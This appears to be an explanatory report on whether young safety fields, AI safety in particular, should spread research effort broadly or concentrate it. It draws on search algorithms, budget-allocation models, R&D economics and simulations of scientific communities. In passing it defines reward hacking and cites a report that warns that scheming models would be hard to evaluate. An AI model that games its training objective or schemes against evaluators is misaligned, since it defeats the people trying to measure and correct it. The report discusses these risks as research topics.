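# Breadth-first versus depth-first research agendas in a young safety field

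## What do "breadth-first" and "depth-first" mean for a research field?

A research agenda is a stated set of problems, with reasons for working on them, that guides what a group or a field does next. Under a breadth-first agenda, researchers put a little effort into many problems, applications or approaches before committing to any. Under a depth-first agenda, they put most of their effort into one or a few problems before looking at the rest. Researchers in every science face this choice, but it is especially hard in a young safety field, where people are trying to prevent harm from a technology and have not yet settled how. Computer security was once such a field, and AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is one now.

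### Two ways to search a tree

Both terms come from computer science, where they describe the order in which a program searches a tree. A tree is a starting point that forks into options, each of which can fork again. Breadth-first search examines every option one step from the start, then every option two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, or to a cutoff set by the programmer, then backs up to the last fork and takes the next branch. *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) analyzes how much time and memory each order requires.

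A search tree might have three branches, A, B and C. Each splits into three, and each of those nine splits into three again, which gives 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 places to look. If a search can check only 12 places, breadth-first search covers the first two levels and none of the third. Depth-first search covers A and everything below it except one place on the third level, but nothing in B or C. If the answer is on the second level, at the first branch under C, breadth-first search finds it on the 10th check, while depth-first search would need 28. If the answer is at the bottom of the first path, depth-first search finds it on the third check, while breadth-first search would need 13, one more than the limit.

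In the worst case, both orders search the entire tree, so the larger difference is in memory. To open a new level, a breadth-first program has to store the whole level above it, which is nine places here and triples with each further level. A depth-first program stores only the path it is on. In an example twelve levels deep from the course slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), breadth-first search needs 10 petabytes and depth-first search needs 118 kilobytes.

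Korf points out that depth-first search requires someone to guess the cutoff depth in advance. If the guess is too shallow, the search finds no solution, and if it is too deep, the program wastes time deep in the wrong branches. The first solution it finds may also be a poor one, but in a tree with many solutions it tends to find one quickly.

Korf recommended a mixture of breadth-first and depth-first search. The program searches depth-first to level one, throws the results away, then starts again and goes to level two, then to level three. On the 39-place tree this takes 54 looks, compared with 39 for a single full search, because most of the places are on the bottom level, which only the last pass reaches. When a tree keeps forking, the shallow passes take little work compared with the deep one.

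Research resembles tree search only loosely. Keeping many half-developed lines of work alive requires people who understand each of them, somewhat as breadth-first search requires memory. Deciding how long to persist with a line that yields nothing is something like setting the cutoff in depth-first search. But a programmer can write a test that tells a solution from an empty branch, and a researcher often has no such test. After a year without success, the approach may be bad, or the problem may just be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this ambiguity. In the model, the best policy sometimes involves returning to abandoned approaches, which it never does when the solver knows the difficulty from the start.

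### Broad in what, and at which level?

A field can be broad or narrow in its problems (what could go wrong), applications (where people could use a safety technique) and approaches (ways to solve one problem). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) separates problems from approaches in its outline of AI safety. The problems are the five from an influential early agenda, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. The approaches include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and AI control, which tries to constrain harmful behavior.

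A research field can be broad or narrow in its problems, approaches and applications, and each can vary separately. Suppose researchers study all five problems but answer every one by training the system on more human feedback. Because they rely on one approach, all five lines of work fail if human raters turn out to be unable to judge what the system produces. If ten teams instead attack only reward hacking, by ten different methods, the field has many approaches but may have nothing to offer when some other failure turns up. A single approach can also have many applications. For example, engineers could use formal verification, which is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, on operating systems, aircraft controllers and web browsers. Calling a field "too narrow" is therefore vague unless the critic specifies whether it is narrow in problems, approaches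 or applications.

The meaning of breadth also depends on who is being broad. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) describes an individual scientist's balance between ideas that are new to them and domains in which they are already expert. A funder or laboratory decides how to divide money and staff. The spread of work across the whole field is the sum of these separate decisions, so nobody may have chosen it. Google DeepMind is an example of a broad laboratory. Its entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes papers on training models out of flattery, evaluating detectors of deception, cybersecurity threats, and how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Each paper still pursues one fairly narrow question.

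Funders and the researchers they fund can want different amounts of breadth. Wu models an investor who funds an entrepreneur in return for part of the value of success. Both want the breakthrough as soon as possible and want the entrepreneur to work hard, but the entrepreneur stays with each approach longer, and tries fewer new ones, than the investor would like. A larger stake in success would push the entrepreneur to search more widely, but it would come out of the investor's share. Although this is a model of venture funding, and grants for safety research rarely pay out a share of anything, it does show that a funder who wants breadth can't assume that hard-working grantees will supply it.

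### Two trade-offs that look alike

The breadth–depth dilemma is the problem of dividing a fixed budget among many unknown options before seeing any results. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, illustrate it with a graduate student choosing courses. The student wants to find the research area most likely to lead to an important discovery, but must enroll before any class has met, and switching is impractical once the semester has started. Taking a few courses in each of many topics may teach the student too little to pick the best one, while taking many courses in very few topics may leave it out. In their mathematical model, the best division depends on capacity, which is the total number of trials or units of effort available before the choice.

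The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the choice, repeated after each result, between trying something new and continuing with what has worked. Each choice brings both a payoff and information, according to *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022), so the difficulty is learning about uncertain options without giving up too much payoff in the meantime.

The exploration–exploitation trade-off and the breadth–depth dilemma differ in when feedback arrives. A researcher who runs an experiment every week and adjusts is trading exploration against exploitation. A foundation that awards five-year grants on a single day faces the breadth–depth dilemma. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) gives dividing a budget among research programs or vaccines as an example of this dilemma. The advice to start broad and then narrow to whatever works is reasonable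 for the researcher but nearly useless to the foundation on award day, because nothing has worked yet. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect the two problems to occur together in practice. They do in research, where the foundation commits for five years and its grantees adapt from week to week within that commitment.

### What makes a field young

In this report, a field is young when it has few people, no shared methods and no agreed measure of progress, even if it has existed for years.

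AI safety meets all of these criteria. According to *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, there is at most about one safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers, and safety research, broadly defined, made up 3.3% of AI publications in 2023. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer, reports that people often describe the field as having no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods.

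The field also lacks good measures of risk and progress. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that the standard tests developers run on their models cover a limited set of risks and do not estimate how likely real-world harm is. *How hard a problem is alignment?* offers a guess that alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is 10 to 20% done, but there is no agreed scale for checking that figure.

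The word "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes fields that have not yet had a paradigm. A paradigm, in his sense, is an achievement impressive enough to win researchers over from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Without one, each writer rebuilds the field from its foundations, and fact-gathering is nearly random because every fact seems equally relevant.

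### What sets a safety field apart

Kuhn's main examples come from sciences that try to explain nature, where gaps in a theory are tolerable. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity became a paradigm even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Gaps are more dangerous in a safety field, because the unexplained case may be the one that causes a disaster.

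The worst failures may also be rare or not yet observed. In that case, researchers cannot rank problems by counting accidents, and a long record of solved problems is weak evidence about the ones still open. One catastrophic failure would also outweigh many that were handled well.

An adversary makes this worse. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson imagines Paddy, who attacks a large software product, and Brian, who defends it with ten million hours of testing a year. After a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and Paddy has found one, yet the chance that Brian's 100,000 include Paddy's one is only 10%. (The figures imply about a million bugs in all.) Brian finds that bug after ten years, by which time Paddy has found nine more. Korf used the same idea in a proof, arguing that if a blind search leaves even one place at the solution's depth unexamined,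 an adversary can hide the only solution there. Korf's adversary is a mathematical device, but in AI safety the adversary could be the system under study. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports no very significant scheming in current models, but warns that if models did begin to scheme, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

Defenders don't necessarily have to find every flaw. *The worst truism in information security* lists defenses that help without removing any flaws. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker has to chain several flaws together, and hashing passwords makes a stolen database worth less. A missed flaw is fatal when there is no other defense behind it. Safety therefore depends less on breadth, because deep work on one general barrier can protect against problems that nobody has listed.

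The field may also face a deadline. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that the field can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because developers keep deploying it in higher-stakes settings. People disagree about how tight the deadline is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. It contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, who still fears that there is too little time. A deadline leaves fewer years both to survey many approaches and to recover from committing to a bad one, so it doesn't by itself favor either strategy.

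### The first-glance case for each

Researchers can't rank problems they have never looked at, and a first look takes little effort. In the 39-place tree, a depth-first searcher with 12 looks learns nothing about B or C, and in a safety field the catastrophe may lie under either of them. Similarly, a plan that needs all its assumptions to hold fails if any one is false. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes this argument but acknowledges that the field also needs depth-first plans.

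The first argument for depth is that a shallow look can teach only a little. Kuhn notes that almost none of the early compendia on electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Their compilers had covered the topic but missed a detail that later mattered. A short trial also leaves Wu's ambiguity unresolved, because it cannot show whether the approach is bad or the problem is hard. Depth can also produce shared methods, since researchers who carry one piece of work through to the end give others something to copy.

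Depth-first agendas therefore tend to start from a problem on which known methods can make measurable progress now, whether or not it matters most. The danger is that this can lead researchers to neglect more important problems. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, another chapter of the same book, Kuhn observes that really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, may have no solution, and that a paradigm can insulate researchers from socially important questions that cannot be stated with its tools. This danger is better known as the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be.

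Kuhn's best example of focus leading to a discovery is the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. Some experimenters of the early eighteenth century believed electricity was a fluid, so they concentrated on conduction and tried to bottle it. At least two investigators independently arrived at the jar in the early 1740s, and Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring casually would have found it. Explaining the jar then helped Franklin persuade the field to accept his theory. But these experimenters had picked a good branch, while another group had settled just as firmly on attraction as the fundamental phenomenon and put off studying conduction for as long as it could.

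## How should a limited research budget be divided among unproven options?

The experimenters who concentrated on conduction were lucky to pick a good branch. A funder with a dozen untested proposals and a single round of grants would want a method that relies less on luck. Moreno-Bote and colleagues solved a simple version of this breadth–depth dilemma, in which nothing distinguishes the options in advance.

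### A fixed budget of trials

In the model, every option has a hidden success rate between 0 and 1, and each trial of an option succeeds with that probability. The decision maker has C trials and must assign all of them in advance. Under the simplest kind of plan, M options get L trials each, so that M × L = C, and the other options get none. The results come back all at once, and the decision maker then chooses the option that looks best. The payoff is that option's success rate.

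How well a plan does depends on how common good options are. If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior), the expected payoff is:

U = 1 − [Σ from s=0 to L of ((s+1)/(L+1))^M] / (L+2)

Let s be a number of successes. Under a uniform prior, an option with L trials is equally likely to get any of the L + 1 possible scores from 0 to L, so the chance that it scores s or less is (s+1)/(L+1). The chance that all M options score s or less is that fraction raised to the power M. The sum of these chances is large when even the best score is likely to fall well short of L.

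The L + 2 comes from how the decision maker estimates a success rate. After s successes in L trials, the best estimate is (s+1)/(L+2), which is more cautious than s/L. For example, one success in one trial gives an estimate of 2/3 rather than 1.

With four trials spread over four options, the sum is (1/2)^4 + 1 = 1.0625, and U is 1 − 1.0625/3, or 0.646. The same calculation gives the other values:

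| Capacity (C) | Options tried (M) | Trials each (L) | Expected success rate (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.646 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.666 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.639 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.853 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.869 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.817 |

Spending the whole budget on one option yields an average payoff of 0.5, the same as picking an option at random, because there are no other options to compare it with. If ten options get one trial each, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but the decision maker can't tell a good option from a lucky one. Testing ninety more options once each doesn't solve this, so the payoff stays at 2/3. When ten options get ten trials each, the winner succeeds in 9.4 of its ten trials on average, which is much stronger evidence that it is a good option.

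With 100 trials, trying ten options gives the highest payoff. Doubling that to 20 lowers the payoff by about 2%, while halving it to five lowers it by 6%. Trying all 100 lowers it by 23%.

### The square-root rule

With up to five trials, the best even split is one trial per option. With six, trying three options twice each (0.667) is slightly better than trying six options once each (0.661). With seven, one trial per option is best again, but only because seven trials don't divide evenly in any other useful way. For large budgets, the best number of options is close to the square root of the number of trials, so a funder whose budget grows a hundredfold should try only about ten times as many options.

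The switch away from pure breadth comes at a larger budget when good options are rare. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compared a poor environment, where the average success rate is 25%, with a rich one, where it is 75%. Pure breadth remains best up to about ten trials in the poor environment but only up to three in the rich one. With large budgets, the best number of options grows as the budget raised to the power 0.64 in the poor environment, compared with 0.49 in the rich one. A hundredfold budget increase justifies about 19 times as many options in the poor environment. If good options become rarer still, the switch point rises steeply. A young field in which most approaches will probably fail therefore has reason to stay broad at larger budgets than the basic rule implies.

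If the decision maker already has grounds to prefer some options, Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect the opposite effect, a best number of options below the square root. They also found that uneven splits can do better. With five trials, for example, the best plan gives two trials to one option and one to each of three others. But the gain over the simple rule is at most about 5% under a uniform prior and close to 10% in the poor environment.

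The advice for very small budgets depends on whether trials can be divided. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) replaces the trials with a fixed amount of time that decision makers can divide as finely as they like. The less time an option gets, the noisier the estimate of its value. When the total time is very short compared with the noise, the best plan is to divide it evenly among exactly five options, however the options' values are distributed.

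Each extra option raises the value of the best one in the set but makes every estimate noisier. With a small budget and M options, the gain is proportional to the expected maximum of M draws from a standard bell curve, divided by √M. That ratio is 0.515 for four options, 0.520 for five, 0.517 for six and 0.487 for ten, so five is the best number by a small margin and a funder who tries eight loses little.

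As capacity grows, the best number of options to try grows more slowly, at a rate that depends on how values are distributed near the top of their range. If values are spread evenly below a ceiling, the number grows roughly as the cube root of capacity. If they follow a bell curve, which has no ceiling, the number M grows much faster, with M × ln M approaching the capacity C. The square-root rule therefore comes from using success rates, which can't exceed 1. It may lead to trying too few options in research where the best results could be far better than the typical good one.

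Research options also tend to open up further options. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* extends the problem to decision trees. It finds that depth is best if capacity is large or good outcomes are common, and breadth is best only if capacity is low and good outcomes are rare. The best deep plans follow about two branches at each fork. Following more or fewer makes a deep plan much worse, but a poor choice of width has little effect on a broad plan.

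### When results arrive in waves

Most funders learn something before they have spent their whole budget, so Moreno-Bote and colleagues let the decision maker run the trials in waves. Each wave gives one more trial to each of the options with the most successes so far, and it can't cover more options than the wave before. The decision maker still fixes the size of every wave at the start.

Above a capacity of three, the best schedule starts broad and narrows to the leading options. It covers more options than the best one-shot plan and gives the leaders more trials. Yet a funder who ignores feedback and applies the square-root rule once does less than 9% worse than the best schedule. This figure probably understates the value of feedback, since a funder who could also change the size of the next wave after seeing results would do at least as well as that schedule.

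When one success is enough, successive waves of projects should grow instead of shrink. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist F. M. Scherer (2011) reports the cheapest schedule for a sponsor who wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods, when each project has a 5% chance of success. The sponsor should start 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. Postponing projects saves money because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. In the model of Moreno-Bote and colleagues, by contrast, a success is only evidence that an option deserves another trial. A field with no agreed measure of progress is closer to this second case, so it has more reason to start broad.

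### How people divide a budget

Vidal, Soto-Faraco and Moreno-Bote tested 126 people on the same problem in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*. Participants played a game on a phone or tablet in which they bought apricots from suppliers of unknown quality. In each round they received between 2 and 10 coins with 10 suppliers available, or between 2 and 32 coins with 32 suppliers. Each coin bought one sample apricot. Participants learned which samples were good only after spending every coin, and then ordered 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had tried. The average share of good apricots was 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the environment. Ninety participants played in one environment, and 36 played in all three.

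With few coins, participants sampled nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. At the highest budgets they sampled about 0.4 suppliers per coin. The change was gradual, without the sharp switch in the theory. The researchers described each person's behavior with an exponent, treating the number of suppliers sampled as growing with a power of the number of coins. In the poor environment the best exponent for the game was 0.88 and participants averaged 0.80. The corresponding values were 0.73 and 0.71 in the middle environment, and 0.61 and 0.69 in the rich one. These exponents exceed one-half partly because the game includes small budgets, where pure breadth is best. Participants adjusted to the environment in the right direction but not far enough, so they sampled too few suppliers where good ones were rare and too many where good ones were common.

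Participants also divided their coins too evenly among the suppliers they sampled. Overall, their orders contained about 3.5% fewer good apricots than the best strategy would have obtained, but the loss in the poor environment was 8.7%. Habit was part of the problem, since people sampled too broadly just after leaving a poor environment and too narrowly just after leaving a rich one, and the effect lasted through the whole block of rounds. Researchers who move into a young field from a mature one might bring a similar habit of depth, though an experiment on buying apricots is weak evidence for that.

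### When options differ in cost

Every trial in these models costs the same and takes the same time. Research projects differ in both, and whether to run them side by side or one after another can depend on their cost. The economist Richard Nelson worked on this question during the RAND Corporation's study of Air Force research policy. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favored parallel projects when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

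Scherer goes through the example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. If several prototypes turn out well, the Air Force finishes only one. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million.

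| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million but cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. When delay is also counted, building three at once is the best plan.

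Nelson had compared only simultaneous prototypes. Scherer added the last row, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, so it suits projects that can wait. When a quick success is very valuable, parallel work is worth the duplication. Scherer's most famous example is the American atomic bomb project, which initially supported five ways of producing bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. The perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

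A little sequencing is often enough to get most of the savings. In another of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 1% chance of success. A sponsor who must start every project in the first year does best with 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. A sponsor who can spread them over two years should plan for up to 174, which raises that chance to 83% and substantially increases the expected profit. A third or fourth year adds little profit.

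Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, asked which option a searcher should try first when trying them one at a time, with the freedom to stop at any point. In his example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the department should start with omega, because starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

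Weitzman's general solution gives each option a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to try the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price next, and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried option. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Outcomes below an option's reservation price don't affect its ranking, because a searcher who gets one can turn to something else. If every option either fails or yields the same prize, the rule reduces to trying the option with the highest chance of success per dollar.

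Weitzman calls this Pandora's problem and represents the options as closed boxes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar example in which a searcher who opens the safer box first should then open the riskier one, whatever the first contained.

This argument for trying long shots early is fragile for a safety field. In Weitzman's example, the advantage of doing so is less than 1%, and it disappears if the department can develop only one technology, because alpha is then far better. A tight deadline also shifts the best policy toward less risky options. In a footnote, Weitzman mentions options whose investigation might cause a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out all rewards. A higher chance of such an accident lowers an option's reservation price, so a dangerous experiment should come later than its potential payoff alone would suggest.

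### Problems that need a minimum effort

A research project may spend its first year building tools and finding out which questions to ask, so a funder who stops after that year learns almost nothing. The finite-sample model has no such start-up period, but the textbook *Optimal Learning* shows how a minimum useful investment can arise even without one. Information is valuable only if it could change a decision, and a single noisy result may be too weak to do that.

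In the textbook's example, an option trails the current favorite by 5 points, and the uncertainty about its value has a standard deviation of 1.5. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, each additional trial is worth less than the one before. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, the value of information follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at first and then rises. In that case, ten trials together are worth several million times as much as the first alone, by the textbook's formula.

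The textbook then gives the example of a coach with 50 basketball players to evaluate and time for 50 shots. If a single shot were a very accurate measure of ability, each player should take one. In the textbook's noisiest case, the coach does best to divide the shots among eight arbitrarily chosen players and ignore the other 42, because giving everyone one shot would mean choosing almost at random.

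Such thresholds don't arise for every problem. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* sets out conditions under which information has increasing returns over some range. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, show that returns diminish once each option has had enough trials. They suggest comparing options at the number of trials that gives the highest average value per trial. For a funder, this would mean fewer grants, each large enough for a serious attempt. If a serious attempt takes six person-years, a field with 60 person-years available can make at most ten, however many ideas it has. But nobody knows the threshold in advance, so a failed project leaves the ambiguity that Wu describes.

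### Approaches that succeed or fail together

The finite-sample model also assumes that a trial of one option gives no information about the others, but research approaches often share methods and assumptions. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* gives the example of an airport machine for detecting explosives. If the machine works poorly, the buyer should also think less of others that use similar technology. Because one trial can provide partial evidence about a whole family of approaches, a funder can survey a field cheaply by testing one member of each family. Weitzman thought it plausible that such informative options should be tried earlier, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier.

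Breadth is also less useful as insurance when projects are similar, because they can all fail for the same reason. The number of projects in a field therefore doesn't show how well diversified it is. Some overlap occurs even by chance. In Scherer's simulation of research as darts thrown at a board of 100 possible payoffs, about 36 of 100 independent throws land on a payoff that an earlier throw has already claimed. He expects more duplication when one organization runs all the projects and favors certain broad approaches.

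### When one success isn't enough

The assumption that only the best option matters fits safety worst. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that Weitzman's rule doesn't cover cases where the payoff depends on all the prizes found. The square-root rule has the same limitation. Ignoring 90 of 100 approaches to one problem may be harmless if one of the remaining ten works, but it is reckless to ignore 90 of 100 problems if several of them could each cause a disaster.

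The case for breadth is stronger when each extra success adds value. In Scherer's dart simulation, a sponsor pays for each throw and collects the sum of the payoffs, which average about $7,000, though most are small and a few are enormous. The sponsor should make at least 100 throws when each costs $4,000 or less, but the best number falls to between 15 and 40 as the cost approaches the average payoff.

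Minimum-effort thresholds, by contrast, favor concentrating the budget. Suppose a field has ten units of effort and five problems that each take four units to solve. An even split gives each problem two units and solves none, while a concentrated effort solves two. If the problems cause separate harms, solving two is clearly better. If any one unsolved problem is enough to cause a catastrophe, neither plan is adequate, and the field needs more resources, more time, or a barrier that protects against several of the problems.

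## Can a field be broad while each researcher goes deep?

The square-root rule is advice for someone who controls a whole budget, but in most research fields nobody does. Researchers pick their own projects, and each can follow only one or two closely enough to make progress. The field can still be broad if they specialize in different topics, but they may all have good reasons to choose the same one.

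### When everyone chooses the better method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. They all agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all use it. In the story, only model building would have worked, so the chemists never find the answer.

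Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two methods, a favorite and an underdog. The favorite succeeds with probability 0.8n/(n+10) and the underdog with probability 0.4n/(n+10), where n is the number of people working on that method. The two outcomes are independent of each other. With the same number of people, the underdog is half as likely to succeed, and each extra person helps either method less than the one before.

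| People on the favorite | People on the underdog | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.727 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.776 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.790 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.778 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.364 |

A split of about 70 to 30 is best, but moving ten people from the favorite to the underdog gives most of the gain. Those ten would add less than one percentage point to the favorite's chance of success, but they give the underdog a 20% chance.

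Yet each researcher prefers the favorite. Working alone, a researcher would succeed with probability 0.07 on the favorite and 0.04 on the underdog. A researcher who sees the field split 70 to 30 and wants to use the method that finds the answer will join the group with a 70% chance rather than the one with 30%. If everyone reasons this way, the field ends up in the top row of the table.

Kitcher worked out when a split is better for the community. In one version of his model, at most one of the methods can work, and each has a ceiling, the chance of success it would approach with unlimited staff. With n people, a method reaches the fraction 1 − e^(−kn) of its ceiling, where k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If the ceilings are p₁ and p₂ and there are N researchers, the community should split whenever

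ln(p₁/p₂) < kN

If the underdog is half as promising as the favorite, the field should therefore split once it has enough people to bring the favorite past half of its ceiling. A very small field may be right to concentrate. The formulas from the example with 100 researchers imply that a field of eight or fewer should put everyone on the favorite.

A researcher can work on a theory without believing it. Kitcher replies that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has little reason to pursue the less likely theory. Researchers have a reason to do so if they care about what the whole community finds out. In the example, the first person to leave the favored method raises the field's chance of success from 72.7% to 73.7%, but moves from a method with a 73% chance to one with a 4% chance.

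Some scientists do make that choice, whatever their motives. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move continents. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

### Prizes for coming first

Kitcher then imagines a neighboring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of working divided by the number of chemists using it.

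In the 100-person example, when everyone works on the favorite, each person has a 0.7% chance of the prize. The first to switch would have a 3.6% chance, so people start to leave. They stop at exactly 70 to 30, where everyone has a 1% chance and nobody gains by switching. Chemists acting selfishly therefore reach almost the best split for the field.

Like Kitcher's, this calculation ignores the possibility that both methods work. If a coin toss decided which group came first when both worked, the split would settle at about 77 to 23, and the field's chance of success would still be 0.789.

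Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the runner-up was. Making the same discovery again usually adds little for society. If it also earns little credit, researchers have a reason to avoid crowded projects and to consider how likely a rival project is to beat theirs.

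Rewarding only the first discoverer works less well when a second result is valuable. *Novelty versus Replicability* argues that Strevens's case depends on findings being replicable, and that this rule discourages checking. In a safety field, a second independent safeguard can be almost as valuable as the first, because it still works if the first one fails. Kitcher's chemists can also tell at once whether an answer is correct. Where researchers have no agreed test of success, a prize may go to the most persuasive result rather than the correct one.

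### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's prize-seekers know each method's chances of success, whereas Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated researchers who have to explore to find out how promising each approach is. The model represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square is one approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills, and the researchers start on flat ground.

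"Followers" look at the eight squares around them and move to the best one that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. A control group ignores everyone else and tries to climb.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both in 100 runs. Mavericks also seemed to help in mixed groups. Adding ten mavericks raised the share of the hills that the group explored from 7% to 15% with 100 followers, and from 17% to 28% with 400. Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks help followers get unstuck, and concluded that a field should have many followers and only a few mavericks, since mavericks probably cost more to support.

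*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found that much of this came from programming errors in the original code. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move to one that was equally good. On flat ground, a follower would therefore step back and forth between two squares forever. A different bug made the control researchers stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

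With the followers' error fixed, 100 followers found both peaks in a median of 52 steps, compared with 54 for 100 mavericks. After 200 steps the mavericks had explored 37% of the hills and the followers 23%, but the repaired control group had explored 67%. Adding mavericks no longer helped the followers, who explored 23% of the hills on their own after 1,000 steps and 21% alongside 50 mavericks, so all of the improvement came from the mavericks' own work.

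Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where the value of one idea depends on which others a researcher holds. When those dependencies were random, copying colleagues' successes made no difference to how well researchers did. When similar combinations had similar value, copying could cut the time researchers needed by about three quarters. Nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape a real field has. The critics argued that this model had not shown that diversity can help a field, but they did not deny that it can.

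Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, noticed another problem. Even in Weisberg and Muldoon's own results, a group of only mavericks beat every mixture. She thought the followers were unrealistic because they kept repeating others' work. In her version, nobody deliberately duplicates work. "Explorers" move as far as they can from others' work, while "extractors" look for an untried approach close to someone else's best result.

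Whether a mixture helped depended on how far researchers could see and move. When they could reach only neighboring squares, groups made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, a group of 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value on the grid, compared with 8% for an even mixture. Extractors seldom came across a successful explorer to follow. Once researchers could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best, and their advantage grew with range up to ten squares, the longest limited range Thoma tested.

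At that range, the mixed groups were also more reliable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation of the value found was 12.5 percentage points for groups of only extractors and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers. When researchers could see and move across the whole grid, a mixture still helped, but progress slowed because extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

Researchers who explore new ideas can help those who develop existing ones, provided that second group notices the new work and can switch to it. This suggests that readable surveys, shared tools and easy retraining could make each explorer more useful in a young field.

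### Agreeing too soon

However, good communication also has a drawback. Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

In his 2010 version of the model, researchers choose between two methods with unknown success rates. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method that currently seems better to them. They then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to to revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence.

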